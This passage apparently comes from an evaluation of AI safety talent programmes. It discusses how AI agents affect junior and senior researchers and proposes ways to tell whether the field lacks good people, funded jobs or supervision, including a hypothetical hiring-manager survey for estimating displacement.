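The employers MATS interviewed said that senior engineers get much more out of AI agents than junior engineers do, because they notice when the code is badly designed. Junior engineers often accept what the model gives them, and someone has to rewrite it later. A senior researcher with five spare hours a week may well get more research done by directing agents than by supervising a fellow. Automation could therefore worsen the shortage of supervision for juniors, even though it saves senior people time.

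Automation could also help junior researchers. If an experiment takes a day instead of a fortnight, a fellow can choose ten questions in a summer rather than one, and find out sooner which were bad. This practice might build research judgment. Anthropic says the ability to frame an agenda and "judge what is worth doing" is increasingly what matters most in AI research, and it is recruiting senior people partly because many of them already have this ability. A fellowship that still spends most of its twelve weeks teaching people to implement someone else's experiment prepares them for the part of the job that is disappearing fastest.

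### Testing for a shortage of people or of places

Accounts of hiring seem contradictory. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job, and a hiring manager said that each round brought in at least 20 people who looked ready to move to the next stage. Yet jobs stay open for months, and one senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a role managing a small team. Most applicants may be unsuitable, or employers might be too cautious or bad at identifying good candidates. These accounts are mostly about operations and management, so they may not apply to research jobs.

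Application counts can also overstate the competition for jobs, because one person may apply for many of them. Suppose 50 jobs each attract 670 applications, and each applicant applies for 25 of the jobs. Then 1,340 people are competing for the 50 jobs, or about 27 per job, which is still a lot.

The auditor of the 17 talent programmes had not seen any public test of whether the field is short of people, and suggested collecting data on how long vacancies last, how often employers advertise them again, how many people apply for each hire, and why searches fail. These would help to tell the possible shortages apart:

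| What an evaluator could check | Too few good juniors | Too few funded jobs | Too little supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a job stayed empty | Nobody met the standard | Few jobs stay empty | Good candidates needed too much help |
| Runner-up compared with the person hired | Clearly weaker | About as good | About as good, but less independent |
| What the employer would do with more money | Raise pay and keep looking | Hire the runner-up | Hire a senior researcher or research manager |

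The most useful evidence would come from asking hiring managers, on the day someone accepts a job, what they would have done if that person had never applied. Suppose they answered for 200 hires, and said they would have taken someone just as good in 120 cases, taken someone weaker in 50, and left the job empty in 30. A first estimate of displacement would be 60%, with a partial gain from the 50 hires who were stronger than the alternative. The evaluator could then look up the 120 runners-up six months later. If most of them had found other alignment jobs, displacement would probably be lower than 60%, though some of them would have displaced other people.

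Hiring managers may overrate the person they have just chosen, so it would help if they rated the finalists before making an offer. The survey would also miss jobs that exist only because good people were available, as when a funder meets an impressive fellow and pays for a new project. The auditor found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that had come close to asking the question. It noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. This suggests that those employers might have missed the person, but it doesn't show how good their next choice would have been.
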